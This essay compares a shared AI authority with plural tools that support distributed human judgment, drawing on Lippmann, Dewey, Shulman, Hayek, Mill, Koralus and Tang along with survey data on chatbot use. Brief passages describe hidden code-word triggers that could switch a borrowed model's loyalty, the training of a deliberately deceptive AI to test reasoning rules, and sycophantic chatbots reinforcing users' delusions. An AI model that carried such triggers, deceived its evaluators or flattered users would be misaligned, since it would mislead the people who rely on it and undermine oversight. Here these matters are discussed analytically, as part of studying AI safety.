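# Central AI Oracles and Tools for Distributed Judgment: One Trusted Advisor or Many Independent Reasoners

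## What an AI oracle is, and what distributed judgment means

An AI oracle is an AI system that people ask for answers and whose answers they largely accept without checking. Distributed judgment is decision-making in which many people and institutions form their views separately and can correct one another. Examples include courts of appeal, rival newspapers, scientific journals and second opinions from doctors. Since chatbots such as ChatGPT came into wide use, philosophers, journalists and AI researchers have argued over whether AI should become a common reference for society or help people and institutions reason better on their own. Some would accept many AI advisors as long as all of them face the same tests.

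Suppose a sixty-year-old woman asks a chatbot whether a newly approved vaccine is safe for her. It replies in four sentences that the vaccine is safe for most people her age, that she should expect a sore arm and perhaps a day of fever, and that there is one rare side effect, whose warning signs it lists. She believes the answer and books the appointment.

Or she opens a tool that gives no verdict. It shows her the main trial, how many people took part and who paid for it. It also shows the decisions of drug regulators in several countries, including one that approved the vaccine only for people over seventy-five, with its reasons. Each source comes with a record of how its earlier statements on vaccine safety held up. She reads for half an hour and makes up her mind.

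She may well end up at the same clinic either way. The chatbot took her a minute, but she depended on its answer being right. The other tool took half an hour and required some understanding of what a trial can and can't detect, but it gave her a chance to notice a mistake. She still had to trust whoever chose which sources the tool displays and how it scores them.

### Oracles, old and new

The history of the word "oracle" causes some confusion. The priestess at Delphi passed on answers from Apollo, and other societies consulted the I Ching or opened the Bible at random. In 1939 Alan Turing borrowed the term for mathematics, as the anthropologist Webb Keane and the AI researcher Ambuj Tewari recount in Fortune's *The GPT Oracle* (2026). Turing's "oracle machine" can get, in a single step, answers that no ordinary computer could work out.

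In AI safety, "oracle AI" first referred to a system design. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom defined it as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. The hope was that this restriction would give a very capable system fewer ways to do harm. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous, partly because an answer can manipulate the person who reads it.

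Here "oracle" means a social role, which doesn't depend on how a system is designed. A chatbot that sends email and books flights fails the 2012 definition, yet it is an oracle in the social sense if its users believe what it tells them. A sealed system that only answers questions fits the definition, but it is not an oracle in the social sense if a team of engineers double-checks every output. The role doesn't depend on the builders' intentions either. In 2021 researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington put a system called Ask Delphi online, which gave moral judgments on any situation a visitor typed in. It drew 3 million queries in a few weeks. Keane and Tewari note that its designers had not intended it as a moral authority and worried that people would take it for one.

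An epistemic authority is a person, body or system whose word others take as a reason to believe something ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge, belief and what justifies them). Relying on such authorities is reasonable, because people can't check everything themselves. Hardly anyone checks the weather service's calculations, and it would be impractical for a patient to re-derive all her doctor's advice. But it matters how people decide whom to believe, and whether they notice when they should stop. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) stress a habit that psychologists call source monitoring, which means keeping track of who made a claim and whether they saw the thing, inferred it or heard it from somebody else. Someone who looks up a vaccine without a chatbot has to search, discard poor sources, compare the rest and write down a conclusion, and she can catch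 an error at any of those stages. A chatbot may combine them all in one reply. The work is a position paper that relies on older studies of people who depended too heavily on automated recommendations, so it gives a plausible mechanism for lost vigilance but doesn't measure how much chatbot users actually lose.

Plural tools are AI tools that help many separate people and institutions reason, compare and check for themselves; the second vaccine tool is a small example. A shared AI authority exists when most of a society relies on one AI advisor, or on a few that agree, to settle questions, so a single person's reliance on a chatbot as an oracle is not enough to create one.

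People in this debate constantly raise two dangers, capture and monoculture, and often confuse them. Capture means that an advisor's answers shift toward the interests of whoever owns, funds or regulates it. This could happen if a vaccine's manufacturer buys a lot of advertising from a chatbot's owner, or if a health minister who dislikes vaccines pressures that owner. Monoculture means that many people or institutions rely on the same or very similar systems and so make the same mistakes, which can happen without anyone intending it.

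Chatbots from competing companies can come to rely on the same source, even though their models are trained separately. *Where Truth Lies* (Chua, 2026) discusses a Washington Post investigation, published just before the US midterm elections, into an obscure website run by one person that had become a key source for chatbots answering questions about the vote. The owner meant no harm, and the site happened to suit the way language models take in web pages, but its errors turned up in chatbot answers. ChatGPT's citations of the site fell sharply once the Post raised the matter. After the story ran, citations by Microsoft's Copilot also fell, while those by Anthropic's Claude rose.

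### A range with several dimensions

Where a society falls between relying on a single all-knowing AI and relying on free discussion depends on at least four things that can vary independently: how many providers there are, how similar their models are, who controls them, and whether the tool gives a verdict or helps the user reach one. A single line between the two extremes is therefore only a rough first sketch.

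The election site shows that the first two can differ, since there were plenty of providers but only one source. If a dozen firms sold curt advisors that had learned from much the same text, each customer could choose among firms, but people across the country would get nearly the same advice. Control is a separate matter. A town council might run an open-weight model (one whose maker has published its trained parameters, so that others can run and alter it) on its own machines. No distant company could then change the council's advisor overnight, but the advisor would probably keep the blind spots it acquired in training. A plural tool can also have a monopoly, as it would if a national health agency ran the country's only medical advisor and had it lay out evidence on both sides every time.

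The last dimension, verdict or help, is the hardest to pin down because it depends partly on the user. Someone who reads only the top line of the source-comparing tool is using it as an oracle, while someone who asks a chatbot for the best case against its own answer, then follows up the references, is using it to help them judge for themselves. This dimension concerns Gutoreva and colleagues most. They contrast "oracle-style centralization" with a pluralism in which people weigh what the AI contributes alongside their own expertise, social norms and experience, and they want the system to justify its claims, signal uncertainty and draw on diverse sources. All of this could happen with one provider, so a reader could accept their whole argument and still have no view on how many AI companies there should be.

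### Lippmann and Dewey

The underlying disagreement is about a century old. In *Public Opinion* (1922), the American journalist Walter Lippmann argued that the modern world had grown too large for any citizen to know at first hand. He thought people act on simplified pictures of it, and he doubted that newspapers could supply better ones. He proposed giving each federal department an "intelligence bureau" of experts, who would assemble facts by something like scientific method. To protect their independence, the experts would have assured funds and tenure for life, and only a trial by their professional colleagues could remove them. They would report mainly to officials, since Lippmann saw no point in burdening every citizen with expert opinion on every question. He was blunter in *The Phantom Public* (1925), where he wanted each person to live free of "the trampling and the roar of a bewildered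 herd".

The philosopher John Dewey admired Lippmann's diagnosis but rejected his solution. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he granted that good policy needs expert inquiry. But he thought that experts who lose touch with ordinary life become a class with private interests and private knowledge, and that people who live under a policy know things about it that nobody else can. He compared them to the wearer of a shoe, who knows best where it pinches even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. He thought democracy chiefly needed better conditions for debate, discussion and persuasion, much of it face to face and local. He was much vaguer than Lippmann about how to create these conditions.

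The philosopher Dan Williams thinks chatbots are now accidentally carrying out Lippmann's scheme. According to a summary of his essay in the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, commercial products give expert opinion to anyone who asks, patiently and without condescension, though they might also narrow the range of views in society. I would not push the parallel too far.

Lippmann's bureaus would have advised administrators, whereas a chatbot advises the public directly, which Dewey might have preferred. Lippmann wanted to protect the bureaus from capture with life tenure and assured funding, which have no obvious counterpart in a company that has to earn its revenue.

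### How far chatbots already play the part

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of US adults use AI chatbots, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. Among all adults, 42% use them to search for information, 20% for medical advice and 13% for news. Sixty percent read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, so some people who don't use chatbots still get AI answers. Chatbot use is concentrated in ChatGPT, which 44% of adults use, up from 18% in July 2023, when Pew worded the question a little differently. Google's Gemini is next at 24%, followed by Copilot at 17%, Meta AI at 14%, Grok at 8% and Claude at 6%.

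*'AI Snake Oil' author sees chatbots evolving into a 'truth oracle'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published in Fortune, misreports a Pew figure when it says that 10% of Americans already treat chatbots as a truth oracle. Pew's 10% are the people who use chatbots for emotional support or advice. The Keane and Tewari essay, which Lichtenberg linked to, describes the figure more or less correctly, but under a headline about one in ten Americans reviving prophecy. Pew's 42% is a closer measure of oracle use, but it is surely too high, since a person can search for something and then doubt the answer.

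In 2025 Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sorted a large sample of ChatGPT messages by what the user wanted. "Asking" messages sought information or help with a decision, "Doing" messages told the model to carry out a task, and "Expressing" messages were reflection or emotional talk. The split was 49% Asking, 40% Doing and 11% Expressing, according to the United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At the daily volume in that title, this comes to roughly 1.2 billion Asking messages a day. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) applied the same categories to conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found that queries about current affairs, health and finance, where believing a wrong answer can do real damage, lean toward Asking.

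OpenAI's newer data point the same way. Practical advice is now the largest category of ChatGPT requests at 28.1%, while writing has fallen from 34% to 21% since July 2024 (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Looking things up accounts for another fifth of consumer messages (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Data*). Advice and look-ups together make up nearly half, though these categories sort messages by topic and so don't correspond exactly to Asking. But OpenAI also describes a shift from asking to doing. Its August report, as relayed by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 in *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026), put ChatGPT at more than a billion users and found them more than twice as likely to have it complete tasks or create content at work as outside it. Outside work, asking was still the largest category.

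All of these figures count questions. An oracle is also defined by users accepting its answers without checking them, and message logs cannot show whether users went on to look at a second source. Pew's evidence on trust is indirect. Among chatbot users, 58% think the tools help how informed they are and 10% think they hurt. Among people who don't use chatbots, 45% give distrust of the tools' accuracy as a major reason. To some extent, Americans seem to have divided into those who find the answers good enough and those who stay away.

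The second group might change their minds if Keane and Tewari are right that opacity is part of what gives AI its authority. Traditional oracles often used chance, such as a random page or a random square on a grid, which made the answer look disinterested and its origin mysterious. Keane and Tewari suggest that language models affect people in a similar way, because nobody can fully trace how they reach their answers. The analogy may well hold for someone who asks a chatbot about the meaning of her life. It seems less convincing for vaccines and election dates, because the non-users in Pew's survey complain about accuracy, and mystery doesn't make answers more accurate.

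Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, expects people to trust chatbots more as they become more accurate. In a keynote to a journalism conference in October 2026, which Lichtenberg attended, he predicted that chatbots could become what many people treat as a "truth oracle", and put the wider shift about a decade away. He argued that today's chatbots combine a language model with tools that search the web, retrieve documents and run code, and that mistakes common a year earlier have become rare. He expects public expectations to follow, much as Wikipedia went from a reference nobody trusted to a fairly authoritative one, and said his young children may never know unreliable chatbots the way adults do. He noted that users on X already settle arguments by asking Grok, and that those who do so are mostly conservatives with little trust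 in the established press. He added, "I'm not saying it's inevitable. I'm not saying it's a good thing."

A decade may be too cautious a forecast for use, given how fast ChatGPT has spread since 2023, though trust could lag. The forecast is weaker for subjects that few pages cover, since better models will not help much if the page they read is wrong. Narayanan's example of a question people would take to chatbots was who is running for political office, and later that month the Post reported on the one-person election site. He also limits the claim to factual questions, and leaves contested ones to journalists and others willing to say where they stand. The vaccine raises both kinds of question. How often the rare side effect occurred in the trial is a factual question, but whether a healthy woman of sixty should accept the risk depends partly on how much she minds a week in bed.

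## The case for a shared AI authority

Carl Shulman, a researcher whose scenarios of superhuman AI have been influential, thinks many of the contested questions that Narayanan sets aside have factual answers that nobody has yet established. He made this case in a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit.

Shulman was talking about social science, history, philosophy and foreign affairs, including questions such as what another government intends or what will follow from a legal manoeuvre. People now treat these questions as matters of subjective judgment, and their biases lead them to different answers. Suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance that a policy will work. Its supporters act as if the chance were 100%, and its opponents as if it were zero. Engineers can settle such a dispute by building the machine and seeing whether it runs.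 Political evidence is rarely that clear, so an advisor that reliably gave the 70% estimate would be very valuable. Shulman expects AI to make a bigger relative difference here than in the hard sciences, even if its answers about politics remain less certain than its answers about chemistry.

He had in mind systems well beyond those of 2024, and he required that people be able to check the advisor's honesty, either themselves or through someone they trust. If a government asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and gets a plan that suits OpenAI, it has reason to doubt the plan.

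### COVID-19 with honest advisors

Shulman's main example is the COVID-19 pandemic, which he estimates did more than $10 trillion in damage. Given the yearly chance of a pandemic, he thinks that spending even $100 billion a year on prevention in the years before the first case would have been worthwhile. Part of that money would have paid for surveillance networks that could identify a new pathogen as soon as the first patients reached hospitals in Wuhan.

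Local officials there may have held back bad news to protect their careers. In Shulman's version, AIs advise them on what is sensible given the aims of the country as a whole, and an official who follows that advice has an excuse if the decision causes trouble. Leaders in Beijing have their own AIs, which piece together the local reports and forecast how an uncontrolled outbreak would harm the party. With an early enough warning, governments could have stopped flights and traced contacts while they still had a chance of containing the virus, as they had contained SARS.

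Testing went wrong in the United States because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention botched its own test and kept others from testing in the meantime. Shulman thinks an advisor the president trusted could have persuaded him to overrule the agency by showing him how the testing failure would hurt his chances of re-election.

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for mass production of Covid vaccines before the trials had finished, was large by historical standards, but Shulman thinks at least ten times as much money would have been justified. European governments haggled over the price and, by his estimate, lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. He also thinks an AI advisor would have recommended challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers to get results sooner, and pointed out specific delays, such as commissions that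 went home for the weekend when they could have decided three days earlier.

Politicians underspent partly because they feared blame. A minister who pays for a useless vaccine is embarrassed, while few people notice when a good vaccine arrives three months late. This is why Shulman wants the advice to be public. If everyone can see what the advisor ("HonestGPT") recommends, a politician can cite it when a reasonable gamble fails, and a politician who ignored it looks much worse when things go wrong. Shulman thinks that if even 5% of voters took such assessments seriously and switched sides because of them, the political effect could be enormous. In *AI and democracy*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) describes a more everyday version, in which citizens' AI agents compare a politician's claims with the evidence and with the politician's earlier statements.

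The story benefits from hindsight. In January 2020 even an excellent forecaster could only have given probabilities, and leaders often act against the odds. The story also has the local official's advisor serve the country, while the president's advisor serves his re-election. Their advice happens to agree because Shulman believes a fast vaccine was both good policy and good for Donald Trump. Wiblin asked whether the Democrats could have asked their advisors how to slow the vaccine down. Shulman replied that most people would find that horrible, and that such sabotage helps the saboteurs only when voters blame the wrong party, which honest AI would make less likely. That is a fair answer if enough voters consult an honest AI and believe it. His 5% figure illustrates how few might be needed, but it isn't evidence that that many would do so.

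### Why rivals' AIs might agree

Shulman expects political parties, countries and religions to build or audit their own AIs rather than all rely on a single provider, and he expects the honest AIs to give the same answers. Each group would train a model to predict real events accurately, then use interpretability techniques, which examine a model's internal workings, to find how the model represents what is true, as distinct from what would please its users.

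Shulman draws a comparison with geology. Religions have incompatible creation stories, yet scientists of every faith agree on roughly when the dinosaurs lived. Someone who can't follow the science can still see that people with opposed loyalties got the same result. Newspapers could then print the answer of a "truth-tracking AI" beside the claims of the interested parties, and anyone who misreported it would be as easy to catch as someone who made an arithmetic error. It would help if each side heard unwelcome truths from a source it already trusted. Shulman imagines Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, telling conservatives that opposition to vaccines was killing conservative voters.

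He also proposes a way to extend this to questions whose answers researchers can't check. They would collect a small set of rules for good reasoning, such as asking whether a conclusion would change if the political sides were swapped. They would test the rules on questions whose answers they know, then train an AI to deceive them while obeying the rules. If the deceptive AI fails and an honest one succeeds, the rules are probably sound enough to try on harder subjects. Shulman thinks this would also shift some moral views, because moral arguments often rest on false claims about the world. One of his examples is the old argument that women should be barred from professions because they did not want to enter them.

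He acknowledges a gap in the training data. A developer can test an AI on what happened to a million separate workers, but there has been only one world economy. An AI that learns from its mistakes about the 2008 recession also learns something about unemployment that year, so the large forecasts that matter most in politics offer few independent tests.

Shulman's "actual best guess" is that AI will bring "largely convergence on empirical truth wherever it exists". He thinks the overall result will be either much better or much worse than the situation today, and he worries about people who would use AI to reinforce their existing beliefs.

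### Converging media and the return of the experts

Shulman's advisors don't exist yet, but the journalist Dylan Matthews argues in *Pro-social media* that ordinary chatbots already pull people toward a common picture of events. His example is the death of Renee Good, whom an immigration agent shot in her car in Minneapolis. When the investor Paul Graham commented on the killing on X, many on the tech right attacked him, and some people in the replies asked Grok to judge. Grok answered that she had not been trying to run the agent over and that lethal force was not justified. Matthews says the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google give similar answers, though Musk built Grok partly as an alternative to them.

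Matthews divides communication technologies into two kinds. A diverging technology polarises people's sense of reality, usually by giving them access to more varied accounts. The printing press did this by spreading Protestant tracts and by letting scholars compare old texts and see that they contradicted each other. Social media does it today. A converging technology narrows the range of accounts, as American network television news did in the mid-twentieth century. He considers chatbots a converging technology because developers train them on much the same text, and because a chatbot behaves in basically the same way for everyone until the user gives it context. A social media feed, by contrast, starts from what each user finds infuriating or exciting.

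Dan Williams, the philosopher who likened chatbots to Lippmann's bureaus, also says that people will converge on expert opinion. In *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (3 March 2026), he argues that social media moved power from experts to the masses, while language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Chris Roper, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, 2026). Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) credits him with the word "technocratising".

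Williams's main reason is commercial. Companies hope to make huge profits by selling expert-level intelligence to everyone, and a partisan or unreliable product would threaten those profits and expose them to lawsuits. Alex Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, adds that developers' most important customers are businesses. Lawyers and bankers need accurate answers, and everyone else benefits. Williams also thinks chatbots persuade better than human experts because they address each person's particular doubts and can keep answering follow-up questions.

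Page argues in *Power to the laypeople!* (2026) that AI will weaken experts' authority. This is compatible with Williams's view, because Page is talking about individual experts and Williams about expert opinion as a whole. Page cites Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a COVID-19 remedy and answered doubters by pointing to his own credentials. A patient with a good chatbot could become more likely to believe what most specialists think and less likely to take one specialist's word for it.

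Matthews and Williams both concede a lot. Matthews is not totally confident, and his biggest worry is sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear. It can lead a chatbot to support one person's delusions while everyone else gets sensible answers. He suspects this happens to a minority after very long conversations, but says he doesn't know. He also grants that the consensus television built among Americans was limited and slanted. Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mostly on his own use of chatbots, according to Hvylya. He accepts that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong". He claims an effect only "at the margin", and thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would do far more to reduce right-wing populism than any change in the media.

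There is some evidence for the milder version of their claim. John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times had the main chatbots discuss 61 topics from a large American election survey with simulated users, half of whom had political views modelled on those of real Americans. Every chatbot nudged the conversation away from the most extreme positions, according to beSpacific's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. Hvylya reports that on average this held even when the chatbot knew the user's politics. But the chatbots did not all nudge users toward the same position. Burn-Murdoch labelled ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek centre-left and Grok centre-right, according to a hostile UnHerd article (2026) that called his analysis questionable at best. Studies with simulated users can show what chatbots tend to say, but not whether real people change their minds.

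### Three benefits and what they depend on

The simplest of the three benefits claimed for a shared AI authority is better answers for individuals. Kotran, whose father takes medicine for diabetes and high blood pressure, asked Claude which of four common cold remedies would be safe for someone on three such prescriptions. With a search engine, he would have had to look up each remedy's ingredients and check them against every drug and both conditions. An emergency physician he consulted thought Claude's answer was pretty reasonable.

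A person gets this benefit if the advisor is better than whatever they would otherwise have used, regardless of what anyone else consults. But the advisor's makers must want it to be accurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue either for the theory or against it. It moved beliefs substantially in both directions, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy ended up trusting AI more than those who heard the case against. An instruction to give only accurate information greatly weakened the false persuasion, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. The patience and command of detail that Williams admires can therefore make a model nearly as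 persuasive when it argues for falsehoods, unless the developer prevents it.

Common knowledge of the facts is harder to get. People have common knowledge of something when they all know it and know that the others know it. Shulman's voters can punish a minister only if the advice was public and the minister can't plausibly claim to have heard something else. A million private chats that give the same answer don't create common knowledge, because no user can see what the others were told. Grok's public replies on X come closer. People must also regard the advisor as honest before the event, and the question must have a factual answer.

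The last benefit of a shared AI authority is that rivals could consult it as a neutral party in a negotiation or a crisis. Wiblin asked how the United States and China could come to trust the same model. Shulman thinks this will be fairly easy once AI is a mature technology, since each country can train its own model and compare the results. It will be harder earlier, when one country is well ahead. The leader will not want to hand over its model, because the model gives it bargaining power, and the other side can't be sure that a borrowed model has no hidden trigger, such as a code word, that would switch its loyalty. Similarly, Russia and China can't find every flaw in a copy of Windows. Shulman wants governments to fund research on detecting or neutralising such triggers, and he wants people whom each faction trusts to help build and audit the models. Rivals may therefore lack a neutral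 party during the period when they most need one. Even a perfect one would settle only factual disputes, and two governments that agree on the facts can still fight over who gets what.

### One system or several that agree

A shared AI authority can be a single system (the strong form) or several systems with different owners that give the same answers (the weak form). Shulman, Matthews and Williams describe the weak form, and some of their arguments would fail for the strong one. Williams's argument relies on companies competing to be accurate, and a monopolist would face less of that pressure. Shulman's comparison with geology requires independent groups, because a single system can't corroborate itself.

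The best arguments for the strong form concern publicity and bargaining. A single official advisor would prevent a minister from quoting whichever of five nearly agreeing advisors suits him. Two governments might also find it simpler to inspect one jointly built model than to reconcile two, and Shulman discusses AI that several states develop together under a treaty. For the cold remedies, it doesn't matter which form society adopts.

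The weak form has its own problem. Shulman counts agreement between rival AIs as evidence because he expects them to reach the truth separately, but Matthews expects them to agree largely because they learn from very similar text. If Matthews is right about the cause, agreement among five chatbots may be little better evidence than one chatbot's answer. Chatbots can also converge on a poor source when they search the web, as they did with the Ballot Brief, a one-man election site that its owner built with AI. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) recounts Washington Post tests in which ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its election answers and Copilot in 75%. Claude had relied on established voter guides from non-profits before it too turned to the site.

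## The case for many tools and independent judges

It took a newspaper to notice how heavily chatbots were relying on the Ballot Brief. People who want AI to strengthen many separate judges would like more outsiders in that position. Their main reasons come from economics, the philosophy of free speech, the ethics of persuasion and worries about power, and a reader can accept any one of them without the rest. (There is also a mathematical reason, that the errors of many judges can cancel out if the judges err independently.)

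### What no centre can know

The economic argument comes from Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian critic of central planning. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues that even if a government could pick the right scientific experts, this would solve only a small part of its problem, because the experts would still lack "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty steamers relies on this kind of knowledge. A planning board can't get it from statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may decide whether a plan works. The knowledge can also be out of date by the time a report arrives. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the people on the spot, who could learn what they need to know about everywhere else from prices. When tin becomes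 scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why.

This argument is more about decisions than facts. Hayek's experts could know whether a vaccine causes a rare side effect, so the argument has little bearing on that question. It applies directly to Shulman's pandemic story, where doctors and officials in Wuhan were the first to know anything.

An AI that talks with everyone does weaken Hayek's premise. A shopkeeper who asks a chatbot to reword an angry email to a late supplier has told the chatbot's owner something that no statistical office would collect. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that powerful AI moves control toward the centre because it writes down local know-how that people used to carry in their heads and lets whoever holds that information process much more of it. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence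 and decentralization*, explains that in their model a company's headquarters no longer needs local managers to make the decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and find the early evidence largely consistent with this. They also warn that concentrated economic power can turn into concentrated political power.

The economist Daron Acemoglu thinks Hayek's point about statistics still holds against even a very powerful language model. But Acemoglu (2023), in an article reprinted by the Ethiopian newspaper Addis Fortune (2026), saw a deeper difficulty for Hayek's followers. Hayek trusted markets to keep information dispersed, while Google and Microsoft, whose business is to centralise information, controlled the market for AI.

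An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives a more technical reason for doubt. Developers train a model to do well on average, which means accepting worse results in rare situations. The model will therefore tend to be weakest on small groups and on anything new, and its answers may give no sign of this. The essay also points out that prices and official statistics are crude summaries too, so the choice is between several lossy summaries. A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute's blog argued that the case against a totally planned economy doesn't rule out one far more centralised than today's, and I find this hard to answer.

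Part of Hayek's premise still holds. People know things they have never put into words, and they hide information from anyone who might use it against them. The shopkeeper, for example, might write fewer emails with the chatbot if its owner opened a grocery business. This supports having many people make decisions, but it does not necessarily support having many AIs, since a thousand shopkeepers who each run their own shop could all consult the same one.

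### Beliefs that nobody has to defend

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that anyone who silences an opinion assumes they cannot be wrong. The silenced opinion may be wholly or partly true. Even if it is false, people who never have to answer it forget why their own view is right and come to hold that view as a "dead dogma". He thought people could be so sure of Newton's physics only because everyone had been free to question it.

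The sixty-year-old woman who books her vaccine on a chatbot's advice is in roughly this position. Her belief is probably true, but if her brother tells her that one regulator approved the vaccine only for people over seventy-five, she won't know what to make of it.

Mill's worry about beliefs held on authority applies to chatbots, though his case against censorship doesn't apply directly, because a chatbot silences nobody. He expected more questions to be settled as knowledge advanced, and he considered this a gain for humanity. He regretted only that people would lose the practice of defending settled truths against real opponents. He wanted teachers to find a substitute for that practice, and gave Socrates' dialogues as an example of one that education had lost.

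Following Mill's argument would take a lot of time. Nobody can rehearse the case for every belief they rely on, and most people are right not to try. Mill also assumes that open argument favours the truth, at least in the long run. In the experiment by Costello and colleagues, a chatbot moved people substantially toward conspiracy theories as well as away from them, which is a reason to be less confident in that assumption when machines do the arguing. One AI could also supply the opposition, since a user can ask it to attack its own answer. On Mill's argument, separate judges are still needed to catch errors that the AI makes both when it answers and when it attacks the answer.

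In *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus applies Mill's point to whole societies. He observes that no central agency decides what counts as "the science". Scattered researchers keep re-examining old results in light of new ones, and he thinks this is part of what makes those results knowledge. He doubts that members of a civilisation with only inherited textbooks and technicians to administer them could claim to know what the books contain, even if every word were correct.

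### Nudges and Socratic tutors

Koralus is mainly concerned with what AI advice does to the person who takes it. He describes a dilemma that arises because modern life presents people with more choices than they can handle. Anyone who refuses AI help may become ineffective, especially in competition with people who accept it, which he calls a loss of agency. But those who accept the help may find that their priorities no longer come from themselves, which is a loss of autonomy. He borrows the phrase "autocomplete for life" for this.

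A designer might hope to escape the dilemma by building an AI that steers people toward what is good for them. Governments have already tried this on a small scale with nudges, which change how a choice is presented in order to alter what people do without removing any option. One example is enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a leading advocate, says that nudges are unavoidable because every choice is framed in some way. Koralus replies that many choices come out the same however they are framed. He also argues that Sunstein's definition fails to separate habits that grew up over generations from defaults that an official designed, which he compares to counting uncharted rainforest as garden architecture.

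Warning labels on sugary drinks have little effect on people with poor self-control and a larger effect on people who didn't need them. Sunstein suggests that AI could show each person the right warning. Koralus asks who would hire an assistant to show them gruesome pictures they dislike, and concludes that the scheme makes sense only if somebody else controls the assistant. It is also hard to hold anyone to account for personal nudges. If one person sees the label and her neighbour doesn't, they have no shared experience to complain about. An AI with a fixed model of what is good for people would also hide the options that the model rules out, so its users would have fewer chances to discover that the model was wrong.

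Koralus proposes an assistant that works like a good philosophy tutor. It aims for what he calls erotetic equilibrium ("erotetic" means to do with questions), where your judgement would stay the same whichever further relevant questions you considered. Suppose you are in a hurry and order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby. You would probably choose the same meal after an hour's thought. If a banner announcing today's most popular dish led you to order something else, you probably wouldn't make that choice after thinking it over. A tutor's question can change your mind too, but if the new view holds up under further questions, he says it is still your own.

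He lists eight design conditions for such an assistant. It should help the user reach equilibrium with as little effort as possible. It should draw its questions from "inquiry complexes", sets of questions that a community of truth-seekers thinks a sound view must withstand, and fit them to the user and the communities she wants to join. It should be private enough to protect freedom of thought, and secure against tampering. The user should own and control it, so that no company or government can alter it or cut it off. To keep assistants adaptable, they should learn from users and each other with the users' permission, compete in an open market, and have replaceable parts.

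Much depends on who chooses the questions. Koralus admits that a tutor's own opinions guide which questions the student hears, and that a sophist can look a lot like a philosopher. The difference is whether the questioner is trying to help the user find stable views, and a user would struggle to tell. Koralus also wants the system to be secure enough that users don't have to second-guess its outputs. He means secure against hackers, but someone who never second-guesses an assistant is using it as an oracle, even if it only asks questions. Many people would also be glad of the pension default, because they would never have done the tutorial.

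### Who sets the goals

The political argument is about who holds power over AI. In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues objected to a vision they called "actually existing AI", which they found in the mission statements of the leading laboratories. In this vision, machines should compete with humans and work without them, and as a result a small group of engineers ends up directing the money and the decisions.

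In the last step of its argument, the paper says that a laboratory that wants credit for a machine that is intelligent by itself has reason to put as many resources as possible into the machine and involve as few people as possible. Its example is the $1 billion that Microsoft invested through OpenAI in a single year, when OpenAI had about 150 staff. The paper calculates that Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, had roughly the same ratio of investment to employees in 1975. Soviet planners could not see enough detail to carry out their plans, and in practice left many decisions to people lower down. The paper paraphrases OpenAI's mission as "universal central planning" for the benefit of all humanity.

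Instead they want technology that complements people, lets them take part in setting its goals, and comes from many approaches that build on one another. They approve of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Computers were already better than people at this task, so AlphaFold gives medical researchers something new to work with. Another of their examples is video calls, which let people work together without imitating any human skill.

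The paper's weakest premise is that autonomous general AI is implausible and unproductive. Siddarth and colleagues wrote before ChatGPT existed, and AI systems have since learned to write large programs and prove new theorems with little help. Acemoglu told Fortune in August 2026 that he still saw little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding, and that jobs in customer service and manufacturing had barely changed. But that describes how employers use AI and doesn't support a claim about what AI can do. The worry about power doesn't depend on the premise, because the owners of centralised AI will be more powerful if it works well than if it fails. Without the premise, though, the plural side can no longer assume that its approach is also the more productive one.

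Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, doesn't rely on that assumption. Tang and Glen Weyl, an economist who also worked on *How AI Fails Us*, lead a programme called Plurality. In their book *Plurality*, they present it as a path between leaving technology to the market and governing AI from the centre. The chapter *What is ⿻?* defines it as "technology for collaboration across social difference". They compare social difference to fuel, which can explode into conflict or drive an engine, and want digital tools to be the engine.

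For AI, this means many local systems. In a speech at Oxford in March, Tang (2026) imagined a school, a city, a clinic and a trade union each having its own assistant, which its members could inspect, challenge and replace. These assistants are modelled on the kami, a spirit in Japanese tradition that belongs to one river or grove and doesn't manage the forest. Each would also need to be able to hand over its work or shut down. In July Tang (2026) added that such systems should be good at finding common ground between communities, rather than try to maximise some abstract measure.

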